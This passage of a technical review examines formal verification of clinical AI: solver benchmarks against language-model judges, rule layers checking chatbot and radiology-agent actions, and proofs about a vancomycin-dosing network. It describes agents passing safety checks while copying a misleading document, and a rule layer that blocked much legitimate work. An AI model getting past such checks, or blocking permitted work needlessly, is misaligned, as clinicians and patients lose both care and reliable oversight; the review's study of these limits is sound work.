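| Social needs | A documented need stays open until someone resolves it |
| Treatment preferences | A patient's stated preference carries over to later visits |
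| Opioid use disorder | Maintenance treatment never drops off the plan between visits |

Some items concern a single decision, while others follow a patient over a series of visits. A separate group, the stress tier, contains harder puzzles that the authors do not present as clinically typical. In some of these, one rule that overrides a contraindication is hidden among many irrelevant ones. The stress tier accounts for 84 of the 612 faults.

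The team determined the correct answers by running each set of decision rules on every possible input and, for courses of care, exploring every reachable state. Using Z3 to supply the answers would have been circular, because the study was of Z3 itself. Each faulty item includes a specific patient or sequence of events on which the team reran the rules and saw the property fail.

Running the rules on every input makes the answers trustworthy, but it also limits what the benchmark can show. Such a run already proves each answer, so brute force had solved every item before the solver started. Solvers matter most for rule layers that are too large to enumerate, and a benchmark built this way can't include any.

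### How the solver checks visits and missing data

Z3 receives a set of decision rules as one nested conditional. For example, the original ibuprofen rules become "if gout then yes, else if anticoagulant then no, else if joint pain then yes, else no". The solver then looks for a patient who satisfies the negated property, as before.

The missing-data property needs two copies of the rules. Suppose the rules rate a patient as urgent if oxygen saturation is below 92% and as routine otherwise. Let U be the urgency they assign, x the full record, and x′ the same record with the oxygen reading marked "unknown". The solver searches for a record where

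U(x′) < U(x)

It might return a patient with a saturation of 88%. This patient is classed as urgent when the reading is available but routine when it is missing, because "unknown" is not below 92%. Treating an unknown reading as urgent fixes this.

For a course of care, the encoding has one state per step, s₀, s₁ and so on. Init describes the starting state, T(s, s′) means that the system can move from s to s′ in one step, and P is the property. Bounded model checking over n steps asks the solver to satisfy

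Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₙ))

Any solution the solver finds is a sequence of events that leads to a violation. For one item, it returned the exact sequence in which staff document a social need and, after several more visits, a faulty maintenance routine closes the need although nobody has addressed it.

The team tried k-induction to rule out violations after step n. This method requires showing that P holds in the first k states, and that any k consecutive states in which P holds can lead only to another state in which P holds. With k = 1, this is ordinary induction. A larger k helps by excluding some of the unreachable states that ordinary induction considers.

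Suppose resolving a need sets a flag for one step, and the next step closes any item whose flag is set. Let P be the property that an unresolved need is always open. Ordinary induction fails because it must consider a state in which the flag is set but nobody has resolved the need. The need is still open in that state, so P holds, but the next step closes it. With k = 2, the solver must also find a state that comes before this one. None exists, because only resolving the need could have set the flag, so the proof succeeds. The team used k-induction to prove that a corrected version of the social-need item never drops the need.

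### A language model found just as many faults

The team compared the solver with random testing, which tried 1,000 random patients or event sequences on each item, and with two language models acting as judges. The judges were GPT-5.5, the strongest model available to the team at the time, and Qwen3-8B, a small model that the team ran on its own hardware. Both judges read the rules under names that gave no hint of the answer, and they had to supply a counterexample for each fault they reported.

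| Method | Faults found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Faulty items declared safe | Mean time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 612 | 0 | 0 | 3 ms |
| GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 602 | 11 | 6 | 30.2 s |
| Random testing | 569 | 0 | 43 | 4 ms |

Before running the comparison, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the solver would find more faults than the other methods. It did find more than random testing, but GPT-5.5 matched it exactly. They argue that the solver's advantage lies instead in the kind of evidence it gives, and in its speed and cost.

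The difference in evidence seems real to me only for one of the two possible answers.

When GPT-5.5 reports a fault and supplies a patient as a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the rules on that patient, without having to trust the model. All its counterexamples passed this check. When it reports that no patient breaks the property, there is no example to check. The solver's "unsatisfiable" result covers every patient, provided that the translation into constraints is right. GPT-5.5 was correct on all 220 sound items, but that doesn't guarantee it will be correct on the next rule set.

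Qwen3-8B illustrates the risk. It found all 528 faults in the eight clinical domains, with no false alarms there, and then gave 17 wrong verdicts on the stress tier. Six of these declared a faulty system safe. (It missed ten faults altogether, and the preprint doesn't account for the other four.)

The speed advantage is large but may not matter much. GPT-5.5 took about 2,000 times as long per item, yet it could finish the whole benchmark in under an hour and a half. That is easily fast enough for a hospital that revises its rules once a month, though the difference would matter more to a developer who reruns hundreds of checks after every edit.

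Three physicians also examined 30 of the items, 20 of them faulty. By majority vote, they found 16 of the 20 faults and raised one false alarm. On the same items, random testing found 18 faults, and the solver and GPT-5.5 found all 20. The physicians caught every fault that needed three or fewer conditions to coincide, but only one of the four that needed six. They agreed only weakly (a Fleiss kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This small test measured how well doctors can debug rules by reading them, not how often they would notice a dangerous recommendation for a patient in front of them.

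### Why random testing misses deep faults

A fault's depth is the number of conditions that must coincide, or the number of visits it takes, before the fault appears. If a single random draw exposes the fault with probability p, then N independent draws expose it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each condition holds independently in a quarter of random draws, the chance of finding the fault in 1,000 draws falls quickly as the number of conditions grows.

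| Conditions that must coincide | Chance per draw | Chance in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 98% |
| 6 | 1 in 4,096 | 22% |
| 8 | 1 in 65,536 | 1.5% |
| 12 | 1 in 16.8 million | 0.006% |

The results in *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* follow this pattern only roughly. Random testing found every fault up to depth four, 56.5% at depth six, all of them at depth eight and 35.7% at depth twelve. The paper attributes the recovery at depth eight to a different mix of items. Depth is only a rough guide to p, since twelve conditions that each hold half the time are as easy to hit as six that each hold a quarter of the time. The deepest groups are also small. The depth-twelve result has a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 61%, which fits 5 faults found out of 14.

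The 43 misses partly reflect the small budget. A fault that appears once in 4,096 draws takes about 12,300 draws to detect with 95% probability, or around 50 milliseconds at the study's recorded speed. But each further condition of the same kind quadruples the number of draws needed, and a tester who doesn't know how many conditions a fault depends on can't tell when to stop. Of the missed faults, 27 were in the realistic items about courses of care, where a need or a treatment disappears only after a particular sequence of visits.

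### When to send a feverish infant home

The team also encoded parts of three published guidelines. One is the American Academy of Pediatrics guideline for infants aged 8 to 60 days who have a fever but look well. A few of these infants have a dangerous bacterial infection, so doctors use age and test results to decide who can go home.

In the encoding, infants of 21 days or younger stay in hospital. Older infants stay if they have any of five findings:

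- a temperature above 38.5 °C
- C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, above 20 mg/L
- more than 4,000 neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) per cubic millimeter
- procalcitonin, another blood marker, of at least 0.5 ng/mL
- a positive urine test

The 53 possible ages and 2⁵ = 32 combinations of findings give 1,696 cases. Z3 proved that the encoding never sends home an infant who should stay by these criteria.

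The team then left the neutrophil count out of the discharge rule, as someone copying the guideline might do by accident:

home ↔ age > 21 ∧ ¬fever ∧ ¬crp ∧ ¬pct ∧ ¬urine

Here *fever* means a temperature above 38.5 °C. The property still forbids sending home an infant with a high neutrophil count, so the solver looked for a case where *home* and *neutrophils* are both true. It returned the case of a 22-day-old with a high count and otherwise normal results.

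The same mistake affects every infant from 22 to 60 days old whose only abnormal finding is the neutrophil count, and these infants account for 39 of the 1,696 cases. The example shows what a solver returns, but random testing with a thousand draws would almost certainly have caught this mistake too.

The 2021 guideline *Evaluation and Management of Well-Appearing Febrile Infants 8 to 60 Days Old*, by Pantell, Roberts and colleagues, supports the counterexample, because a 22-day-old with an abnormal blood marker should not go home. For an infant of 22 to 28 days to go home, the guideline also requires a spinal fluid test that is normal or shows only a common virus. The original encoding, which the preprint calls faithful, has no variable for spinal fluid, so it can allow the discharge of an infant whom the guideline would keep in hospital.

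For infants of 29 to 60 days, the encoding is too strict. Pantell and colleagues allow oral antibiotics and close observation at home for an infant with a positive urine test and normal blood markers. The property in the preprint forbids discharging any infant with a positive urine test. Unless "discharge" excludes supervised care at home, a system that followed the guideline would fail the check. The neutrophil threshold also depends on whether the hospital can measure procalcitonin. It is 4,000 if the hospital can and 5,200 if it can't.

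Z3's proof is still correct, but it shows only that a simplified set of rules satisfies a simplified property. No solver could have detected what both left out, but a pediatrician could have by comparing the encoding with the guideline.

The other two guidelines cover dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy and clot-dissolving treatment for stroke. The planted errors were again small transcription mistakes. Under the pregnancy guideline, for instance, a woman needs urgent treatment if her systolic pressure is at least 160 or her diastolic pressure is at least 110. Changing "or" to "and" leaves a woman with a pressure of 165/100 untreated.

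### When the facts are wrong

In CIV-Bench, each rule system is supplied with the facts it needs. In a working agent, the language model may have to extract them from text. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule layer for mental-health chatbots in which a language model supplies 15 of the 16 facts about each conversation. Two clinicians settled the rules, one of which requires a reply to someone in crisis to include a recognized crisis resource. Z3 proved seven properties of the rules, and a separate program checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts, but neither tested whether the language model extracts the facts correctly.

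The team later revised the rules and reworded the questions they put to this model. On 500 borderline health conversations, the share of replies the system blocked rose from 6% to 16%. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one outcome, so almost all the increase came from the model's new answers. The proofs held throughout. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can be no better than the extracted facts.

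Rules can also fail to catch an error even when they work as intended. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on simulated hospital paperwork. Before an agent could write to the record, software checked 11 rules, such as that a cited report must exist and be up to date. Nobody had formally proved anything about these rules, so the study does not test verification, but it gives an idea of how much a rule layer can achieve.

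With only basic permission checks, 19.4% of runs contained a serious error. The rules lowered this to 16.7%, though the difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5). Adding a second language model as a checker lowered it to 13.2%.

Many of the remaining errors came from misleading documents. In one scenario, a letter from another hospital names the wrong side for a collapsed lung. The rules mostly check details such as whether a cited document is real, current and about the correct patient, and an agent that copies the letter can satisfy those checks. Proving that the rules work as written would not have prevented this error.

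The rules also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Only 71 of their 196 blocks (36%) stopped an actual error. Half of the unnecessary blocks came from one default that rejected any status claim for which nobody had written a rule. The agents could revise and resubmit, so they completed no fewer tasks, but in a hospital each unnecessary block could take up someone's time. CIV-Bench doesn't measure this lost time, since its false alarms are mistakes by the verifier.

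### Which decisions to put in the rules

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* acknowledges most of these limits. Its rule systems are synthetic and finite, and the team has not tried the method on a live clinical system. A physician on the team wrote the safety properties as illustrations. The team did not run any commercial safety filters, but suggests that a language model reading a clean set of rules probably does better than such filters would. The paper also states that it does not prove the properties clinically correct or show that the rules match a deployed system.

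Another limit is the code that translates rules into constraints, which the team wrote with the help of a language model. They checked it by comparing the solver's verdicts with the results of enumeration. This is good evidence for the 832 items, but the same check can't be done on a rule layer too large to enumerate. A user could still replay any counterexample, but would have to trust the translation whenever the solver reported that a property holds.

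The preprint ends with a proposal, influenced by work on guaranteed-safe AI, to grade methods by the evidence they provide. Safety filters and language-model judges can check any content, including free text, but provide no guarantees. Unit tests add concrete evidence about the cases they cover, and runtime monitors enforce rules while the system runs. A solver can prove properties of a finite rule layer, and interactive proof is for the few most critical decisions, where the extra labor is worthwhile. The preprint describes this proposal as a position, and the study measured only some of the grades.

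Their proposal seems a sensible way to divide the work. A block on two interacting drugs belongs in the rules because it depends on only a couple of coded entries in the record. Deciding which of two documents gives the correct side for a collapsed lung doesn't belong there, but a rule could still help by stopping the agent whenever the documents disagree and referring the case to a person. Eminovic and colleagues recommend something close to this.

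## A neural network that doses vancomycin

A neural network that sets drug doses has no explicit rules for a solver to analyze. Each dosing decision also depends on earlier ones, because some of the drug is still in the blood when the next dose is due.

Vancomycert, the June 2026 case study used earlier as an example of interactive proof, addresses both difficulties. Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little fails to cure the patient, and too much can damage the kidneys. In a clinical study that Sirman and colleagues cite, 31.7% of patients had kidney damage. Their network proposes a dose every 12 hours, and three programs are used to verify it. Marabou, a solver for neural networks, checks one property of the network. The proof assistant Rocq shows that any network with this property keeps the drug within the toxic limit after any number of doses. Vehicle, a language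 for writing requirements about networks, links the two.

### How the drug enters and leaves the blood

The one-compartment model treats the body as a single well-mixed container. A swallowed dose passes into the blood at a rate proportional to the amount not yet absorbed, and the body removes the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration. After a dose of D milligrams, the concentration at t hours is

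C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ is the absorption rate and kₑ is the elimination rate. V is the volume of distribution, the volume of fluid that would hold the drug at the concentration found in the blood. V can be far larger than the volume of the blood because the drug also spreads into other tissue.

The concentration rises while absorption outpaces elimination and then falls. It peaks at

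t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ)

The paper gives no values for these constants, so the numbers below are round figures for illustration. With absorption at 1 per hour, elimination at 0.1 per hour and a volume of 50 liters, the concentration peaks after about 2.6 hours, when each milligram has raised it by about 0.0155 mg/L. We call this peak rise per milligram r.

The concentration after several doses is the sum of the curves for the individual doses. This sum is exact because the model assumes that the body clears drug at a rate proportional to its concentration. Sirman and colleagues call the sum an overestimate, on the grounds that the body clears more drug when the concentration is high, but the model already accounts for this, so the sum adds no safety margin.

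### The largest dose within the limit

Suppose the concentration just before a dose is c and the toxic limit is L. The dose is safe if the current concentration plus the highest rise the dose can cause stays within the limit:

c + r·D ≤ L

If the limit is 20 mg/L and the patient is at 12 mg/L, the dose may add at most 8 mg/L. Dividing 8 by r gives a largest permitted dose of about 517 mg.

This condition is conservative because it adds the peak of the new dose to the full 12 mg/L, even though the body clears some of the old drug while it absorbs the new. In this example, the actual peak concentration is 17.7 mg/L.

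The same condition preserves the invariant described earlier, that the concentration is within the limit before every dose. If doses are at least t* hours apart, every previous dose has peaked by the time the next is given, so the drug already in the blood only declines from c. The new dose adds at most r·D, so the total stays within the limit until the following dose.

Some verifiers instead track every state the network and the patient could reach together, one step at a time. Sirman and colleagues point out that the approximation errors of these tools grow with each step, so they can't give a guarantee that holds indefinitely. Using the invariant avoids this problem because it doesn't require computing the later states.

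Doses 12 hours apart easily meet the requirement on the interval when the peak comes after 2.6 hours. But a drug absorbed at 0.1 per hour and eliminated at 0.05 per hour would peak after 13.9 hours, so the theorem would not cover it at the same dosing interval.

### The network and the two proofs

The network takes five numbers: the drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and a single output, the dose, for a total of about 9,100 learned parameters. It was trained only on simulated patients. A simple rule-based program treated 50 of them for 24 simulated days, making one decision every 12 hours, and the network learned to imitate these decisions from about 2,400 examples.

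Solvers such as Marabou accept only linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, but the drug model contains exponentials. Once the constants are known, r is a fixed number, so the condition c + r·D ≤ L is linear in the concentration and the dose. It also concerns only a single decision. Marabou checks that the network satisfies this condition, and the Rocq proof covers the exponentials and the induction.

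Marabou checks the condition for every combination of inputs within these ranges:

- a concentration from zero to the limit
- a temperature from 36.5 to 40 °C
- a white cell count from 7,500 to 20,000 per microliter
- an age from 18 to 89 and a weight from 50 to 100 kg

A healthy adult's white cell count is roughly 4,000 to 11,000, so a patient's count may well drop out of the verified range as the infection clears up. The proof doesn't cover the doses the network proposes from then on.

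The user supplies the constants kₐ, kₑ and V for each patient and reruns the check, since they are not inputs to the network. In the simulation that produced the training data, V varied with age and weight, but the verified condition can't include that dependence because the condition would no longer be linear. Each check therefore uses one fixed volume across the whole range of weights. If someone verified the network with a volume of 50 liters and used it on a small patient whose true volume was 35 liters, a 517 mg dose could raise the concentration by 11.4 mg/L instead of 8 mg/L.

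The Vehicle software addresses a problem that Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (*Vehicle*, 2024) call the embedding gap. Networks learn best from rescaled inputs, so the vancomycin network receives a concentration of 12 mg/L with the training average subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation. A query for Marabou has to use the rescaled numbers, while a theorem about a patient has to use milligrams per liter. If people write both by hand, they have only their own judgment to confirm that the two express the same requirement. With Vehicle, they write the requirement once, in clinical units, and the software generates both versions. It also stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, so the proof stops working if someone retrains the network.

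Daggitt and colleagues had tried this division of labor on a toy car that a network steers in a crosswind. Sirman and colleagues needed two further adjustments. The exponentials in r are generally irrational numbers, which Vehicle cannot represent, so the user supplies an upper and a lower estimate for each and Rocq has to confirm that the true value lies between them. (The paper's text gets the direction of the rounding backward, but its printed specification has it right.)

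The other adjustment concerns concentrations at or near the limit L. Marabou checks a property by searching for violations, and it can't handle strict inequalities. To prove that the concentration never exceeds L, it would have to search for concentrations strictly above L. The team instead proved that the concentration stays strictly below L, so that Marabou could search for concentrations of at least L. But if a patient is already at L, no dose can bring the concentration below it. For concentrations in the top 1% of the range, the specification instead requires the proposed dose to be below a tiny threshold and treats any such dose as zero. The pump in a real device would have to do the same.

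### How a solver checks the network

Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum z and then applies a function called ReLU, which returns z if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the set of units with positive z were fixed, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, and standard methods for linear constraints would answer the question quickly. The problem is difficult because this set varies from patient to patient.

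*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, includes a two-unit network small enough to check by hand. The network's inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1.

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₂ − x₁

y = 2·ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₁)

Desmartin and colleagues ask whether the output y can lie between 4 and 5. Bound propagation alone shows that it cannot. The solver computes that z₁ lies between 0 and 3 and z₂ between −1 and 1, so y is at most 2·1 − 0 = 2.

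The bound of 2 on y doesn't rule out a value of 1.5. It is loose because it combines the highest value of z₂ with the lowest value of z₁, and no single input produces both. The solver therefore splits the problem into cases by the sign of z₂.

- If z₂ is zero or negative, then y = −z₁, which is at most 0.
- If z₂ is zero or positive, then y = 2(x₂ − x₁) − (2x₁ + x₂) = x₂ − 4x₁, which is at most 1.

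Neither case reaches 1.5, so the answer is "unsatisfiable" and the property holds. Splitting on z₁ was unnecessary because the bounds had already shown that it is never negative.

For the vancomycin network, the solver searches for a patient within the ranges for whom c + r·D exceeds the limit. With 192 hidden units, there are 2¹⁹² combinations of signs, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, which is too many for any solver to check one by one. The solver instead uses bounds to fix the signs of many units in advance and to discard whole groups of combinations at once. It can also split an input range, for example by checking low and high concentrations separately, which tightens the bounds in each part.

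### Why some networks defeat every method

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A solution is easy to check because, given the sign of each unit's input, only linear constraints remain. But a method guaranteed to find solutions quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method.

Finding a solution is hard because a logic puzzle can be encoded as a network. Take the statement "a or not b or c", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if the statement is false and 0 if it is true. A puzzle with a hundred such statements needs a hundred such units, and it has a solution exactly when some input of 0s and 1s makes them all output 0. A few more units can exclude values between 0 and 1, because for each input x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. A verifier that was fast on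 every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and solving such puzzles is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

The annual competition for network verifiers uses disguised puzzles as a test because their answers are known in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. The previous round had eight teams and 25 sets, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winner of the latest round, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The table compares some of the competition's networks with the one in Vancomycert.

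| Network | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Vancomycin dosing | 5 | about 9,100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 |
| Sentence classifiers, one of them for medical queries | 30 | 4,000 |
| Photograph classifier with 200 categories | 9,408 | 3.6 million |
| VGG16, a large photograph classifier | about 150,000 | 138 million |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the problems for the largest network involve changing only one pixel of one photograph. The collision-avoidance network is tiny, but its requirements cover wide ranges of flight conditions, and when its creators first verified it, some checks took days and others never finished. One set of problems in the 2026 competition comes from six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. With 1,000 seconds for each check, α,β-CROWN still failed to settle 5% of 60,000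 checks, and 14% of those for the hardest network.

The vancomycin network is most like the collision-avoidance network, with five inputs and a requirement that covers their full ranges. Current tools can easily handle a network like this. Sirman and colleagues say that Marabou can handle up to 68 million nodes, citing the 2024 competition, but this figure looks like a mix-up. In the 2026 report, 68 million is the number of parameters, not nodes, in the largest network of one image-generation set. Marabou didn't enter that year.

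### Trusting the solver's answer

Vehicle passes Marabou's result about the network to Rocq as an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The theorem about the patient depends on this axiom, and Rocq will still accept the theorem's proof if the result is wrong.

Eight of the 13 network verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organizers marked as incorrect. The winner had one, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. These counts include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, but only a false proof would put a patient at risk. False proofs are also harder to catch, because on most problems nobody knows the right answer unless some tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs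 that can be checked independently.

Such a check already exists for Marabou. In the small network above, each case ended in a contradiction that anyone can confirm by adding a few constraints, much as the chemotherapy schedule reduced to 0 ≤ −28. For instance, if z₂ is positive, the constraints y ≥ 1.5, y = x₂ − 4x₁, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≥ 0 give 1.5 ≤ 1. Marabou can record the sum for each case. A checker then has to repeat the sums and confirm that the cases cover every possibility, which is far simpler than finding the cases and sums.

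Desmartin and colleagues wrote a checker of this kind in the proof assistant Imandra, and proved that if it accepts a record, the network really has no violation. The checker uses exact arithmetic, so it makes no rounding errors. They ran it on 456 results about two networks, one with 137 ReLU units and one with 32, and it confirmed them all. Marabou took between five and six seconds per problem on average, and the checker took about 25 seconds more. They had turned off some of Marabou's shortcuts and left out the longest proofs. Even so, the vancomycin network has only 193 ReLU units, counting the output, and waiting half a minute or even an hour for a checked result seems a minor delay for a controller that doses patients.

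Two gaps would remain. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that Vehicle translates requirements correctly into solver queries, but not that it translates them correctly for the proof assistant. The proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a real device rounds. Rounding in the network would probably change a dose by a negligible fraction of a milligram. Rounding inside the solver is more worrying, because it could produce a wrong result that the proof assistant then accepts as an axiom.

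### When the patient differs from the model

Suppose all the software is correct and the patient's kidneys begin to fail. The elimination rate drops from 0.1 to 0.03 per hour, but nobody updates the constants. At 12 mg/L the network may still propose 517 mg, and the concentration now peaks at about 20.2 mg/L, just over the limit. The proof no longer covers this patient, because Marabou checked the condition using the old rate. With the new rate, c + r·D is 21.3 mg/L.

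The breach is small because the condition was cautious to begin with. In this example, the elimination rate has to fall by about two-thirds before the concentration passes the limit. Later doses are more dangerous because, in the printed theorem, the network's input is the concentration that the model calculates, not one from a blood test. If a hospital also relied on the calculation, the model would predict 7.1 mg/L at the time of the second dose, when the true concentration was 15.8 mg/L. The condition would then allow up to 835 mg, and the concentration would reach about 29 mg/L. Regular blood tests would protect this patient better than the theorem does, because the condition would limit the second dose to 271 mg and the concentration would peak at about 19.4 mg/L, even with the wrong elimination rate.

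A hospital could also run the check with the lowest elimination rate it thinks plausible. The peak rise r gets smaller as elimination gets faster, so a proof for 0.03 per hour also covers patients who clear the drug more quickly. The largest dose at 12 mg/L would then be 446 mg, so patients with healthy kidneys would get somewhat less than they could safely take. This precaution seems worthwhile for vancomycin because the drug can damage the kidneys, which slows its elimination.

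Even then, peak concentration may be the wrong thing to limit. Doctors usually judge vancomycin exposure by the concentration just before a dose or the total over a day. In the model, the total exposure from one dose is D/(V·kₑ). The fall in kₑ from 0.1 to 0.03 raises the peak by only 14% but more than triples the total exposure.

The equations also get the drug's route wrong, because they describe a swallowed dose. PDR's *Vancocin*, a drug reference page, lists capsules and an oral solution, but very little oral vancomycin passes from the gut into the blood, and doctors use it mainly for gut infections. For a severe infection elsewhere, they inject the drug into a vein. Without slow absorption, the concentration in the blood peaks higher, as the table shows for the same 517 mg dose in a patient at 12 mg/L.

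| How the drug is given | Elimination per hour | Peak concentration |
|---|---|---|
| By mouth, as in the model | 0.1 | 17.7 mg/L |
| By mouth | 0.03 | 20.2 mg/L |
| Into a vein over one hour | 0.1 | 20.7 mg/L |
| Into a vein over one hour | 0.03 | 21.8 mg/L |

A dose that the invariant permits can therefore break the limit in a patient with healthy kidneys when a nurse gives it in the usual way. In principle, this is easy to fix by assuming that the whole dose enters the blood at once. The dose would then raise the concentration by D/V, so the condition would become c + D/V ≤ L and the largest dose would be 400 mg. That condition is still linear, and it is also safe for a slower infusion. Sirman and colleagues say their method applies to any oral drug with a change of constants, and it might suit a drug that is easily absorbed from the gut better than it suits vancomycin. They also acknowledge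 that models with several compartments describe vancomycin more accurately, and these would need a new proof.

The last discrepancy is in the theorem itself, which allows a patient to start treatment with vancomycin already in the blood. But the formula for the total concentration, in both the paper's equations and its printed Rocq code, leaves out this initial amount and adds up only the doses that the network gives.

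The first dose is still safe because the network's condition includes the starting concentration, but the second may not be. Suppose the patient who starts at 12 mg/L with healthy kidneys gets a first dose of 517 mg. After 12 hours the true concentration is 7.1 mg/L, of which 3.6 is left over from before treatment. The formula counts only the other 3.5, so a network given this figure could recommend 1,068 mg and still satisfy the condition. The true concentration would then peak at 22.1 mg/L, while the total in the theorem stayed below 20.

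A controller that read a measured concentration would not make this mistake, because the network's condition holds for any concentration it receives, but the theorem as printed describes a different controller. Adding the term c·e^(−kₑt) for the drug already present at the start would fix the formula. The same induction should still work, because the concentration of this drug can only decline.

### A network that gives almost nothing

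Like the repaired ibuprofen rules, the specification does not require treatment. A network that always proposed a thousandth of a milligram would pass, as long as that dose was below the threshold for counting as zero. Sirman and colleagues say they have not evaluated their network's performance, because they built it to demonstrate the method.

A further requirement could exclude the useless network. For example, it could require the next dose to be large enough that c + r·D is at least 15 whenever a patient has a temperature of at least 38.5 °C and a concentration of at most 10 mg/L. This is linear too, so Marabou could check it for a single decision. A guarantee over the whole course would take more work in Rocq, since the proof would have to show that the concentration never falls too low between doses, when 70% of the drug in the blood disappears in the example.

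Trials are needed to show whether patients do better. *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion* (Deschepper, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial of dosing with a patient-specific drug model at Ghent University Hospital. The patients received vancomycin as a continuous infusion, which makes the concentration climb toward a plateau without a separate peak after each dose. Vancomycert's theorem would therefore not apply to them, even if the network turned out to dose well.

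A line of ordinary code could provide the same guarantee more simply. The largest safe dose has an explicit formula, (L − c)/r, so the code could reduce any larger proposed dose to that amount. The theorem in Rocq would then hold for any network, and Marabou would be unnecessary. This applies the approach of the rule layers around clinical agents to a number. Verifying the network itself seems more useful where no short formula gives the safe doses, as may be the case in closed-loop insulin control, or where frequent overrides would make the treatment worse.

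### Models made of decision trees

Decision trees and tree ensembles are much easier to turn into logic than neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the heart rate is above 120, and each path through them ends in an answer. A tree ensemble combines the answers of many trees by vote. Each test can become a true-or-false variable, as in the gout example, and the solver needs no ReLU functions and little arithmetic beyond counting votes. The problem can still become hard with many trees, because the solver has to find one patient who fits a path through every tree.

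*Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (Gisolfi, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, applies this approach to models for critical care. It aims to meet a safety requirement without retraining the model, by changing only the number of votes needed to trigger a prediction.

As an invented example, suppose 100 trees vote on whether a patient is in danger, and the model raises an alarm at 50 votes. It must always raise one when oxygen saturation is below 80%. A solver searches all possible patients with saturation that low for the one with the fewest votes, and finds a case with 37. Lowering the threshold to 37 therefore meets the requirement. Lowering it further would only add false alarms, and any higher threshold would miss at least one possible patient. Gisolfi likewise describes the best threshold as the point where false positives can't fall any further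 without compromising safety.

The patient with 37 votes might have a combination of readings that no living person could have, and the hospital would then tolerate extra false alarms for no benefit. Gisolfi limited one search to points near 837 training samples. This excludes many impossible patients, but the guarantee then covers only people who resemble those in the data. The thesis also compares two ensembles trained on identical records, one with a nurse's labels and the other with a doctor's. A threshold can be provably safe for either model, but the proof doesn't show whether the nurse or the doctor judged the patients correctly.

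A decision tree could also set vancomycin doses. It gives the same dose to every patient on the same path, so we only need to check the highest concentration on that path. If a path gives 500 mg to patients between 8 and 13 mg/L, the worst case is 13 + 7.7 = 20.7 mg/L, which is over the limit. Ending the path at 12.2 mg/L would fix this, but the dose would then jump at 12.2, so two patients with almost the same blood test result could get quite different doses.

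## Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. An automated delivery system handles part of their insulin dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, a program calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin. Each dose changes later readings, so this is a closed loop like the one in the vancomycin study, but with 288 decisions a day instead of two.

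Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) report in *Glycemic Safety Tube* that more and more people use commercial "hybrid" systems, which typically still need the user to announce meals. Controlling glucose in daily life without the user's help remains difficult. The usual target is to keep at least 70% of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

Too much insulin is a more urgent danger than too little. An overdose can kill within hours (Venugopalan, Vijayanand et al., 2024, *GlucOS*). A severe lack of insulin can kill within days, but high glucose does most of its damage over years. Injected insulin can take up to six hours to act fully, and the pump can't remove it. The controller can only stop giving more and warn the patient to eat sugar. Whether a dose is safe therefore depends on the patient's glucose level hours later, and researchers have tried to provide assurance that this level will be safe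 using proofs, safety filters and statistics.

### A proof about three equations

The Glycemic Safety Tube is a controller with a theorem about the Bergman minimal model, a standard description of how insulin lowers glucose:

dG/dt = −S·G − X·(G + B) + D

dX/dt = −p₂·X + p₃·I

dI/dt = −n·(I + J) + u/V

G is how far glucose is above its resting level B, and I is how far insulin in the blood is above its resting level J. X is the effect of that insulin on the tissues, D is the glucose arriving from food, and u is the pump rate. V is the volume the insulin spreads through. In the first equation, glucose returns toward its resting level at a rate set by S, while food raises it and insulin lowers it. The other two equations describe the delay between a change in the pump rate and its effect.

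The controller works through these equations backward. It first sets a target insulin effect, which is zero for glucose up to 125 mg/dL, the middle of the safe range, and rises to a maximum, κ, at 180 mg/dL. It then calculates the blood insulin level needed to produce that effect, and the pump rate needed to reach that level.

According to the theorem, glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL forever, and the pump never exceeds its limit, under these conditions:

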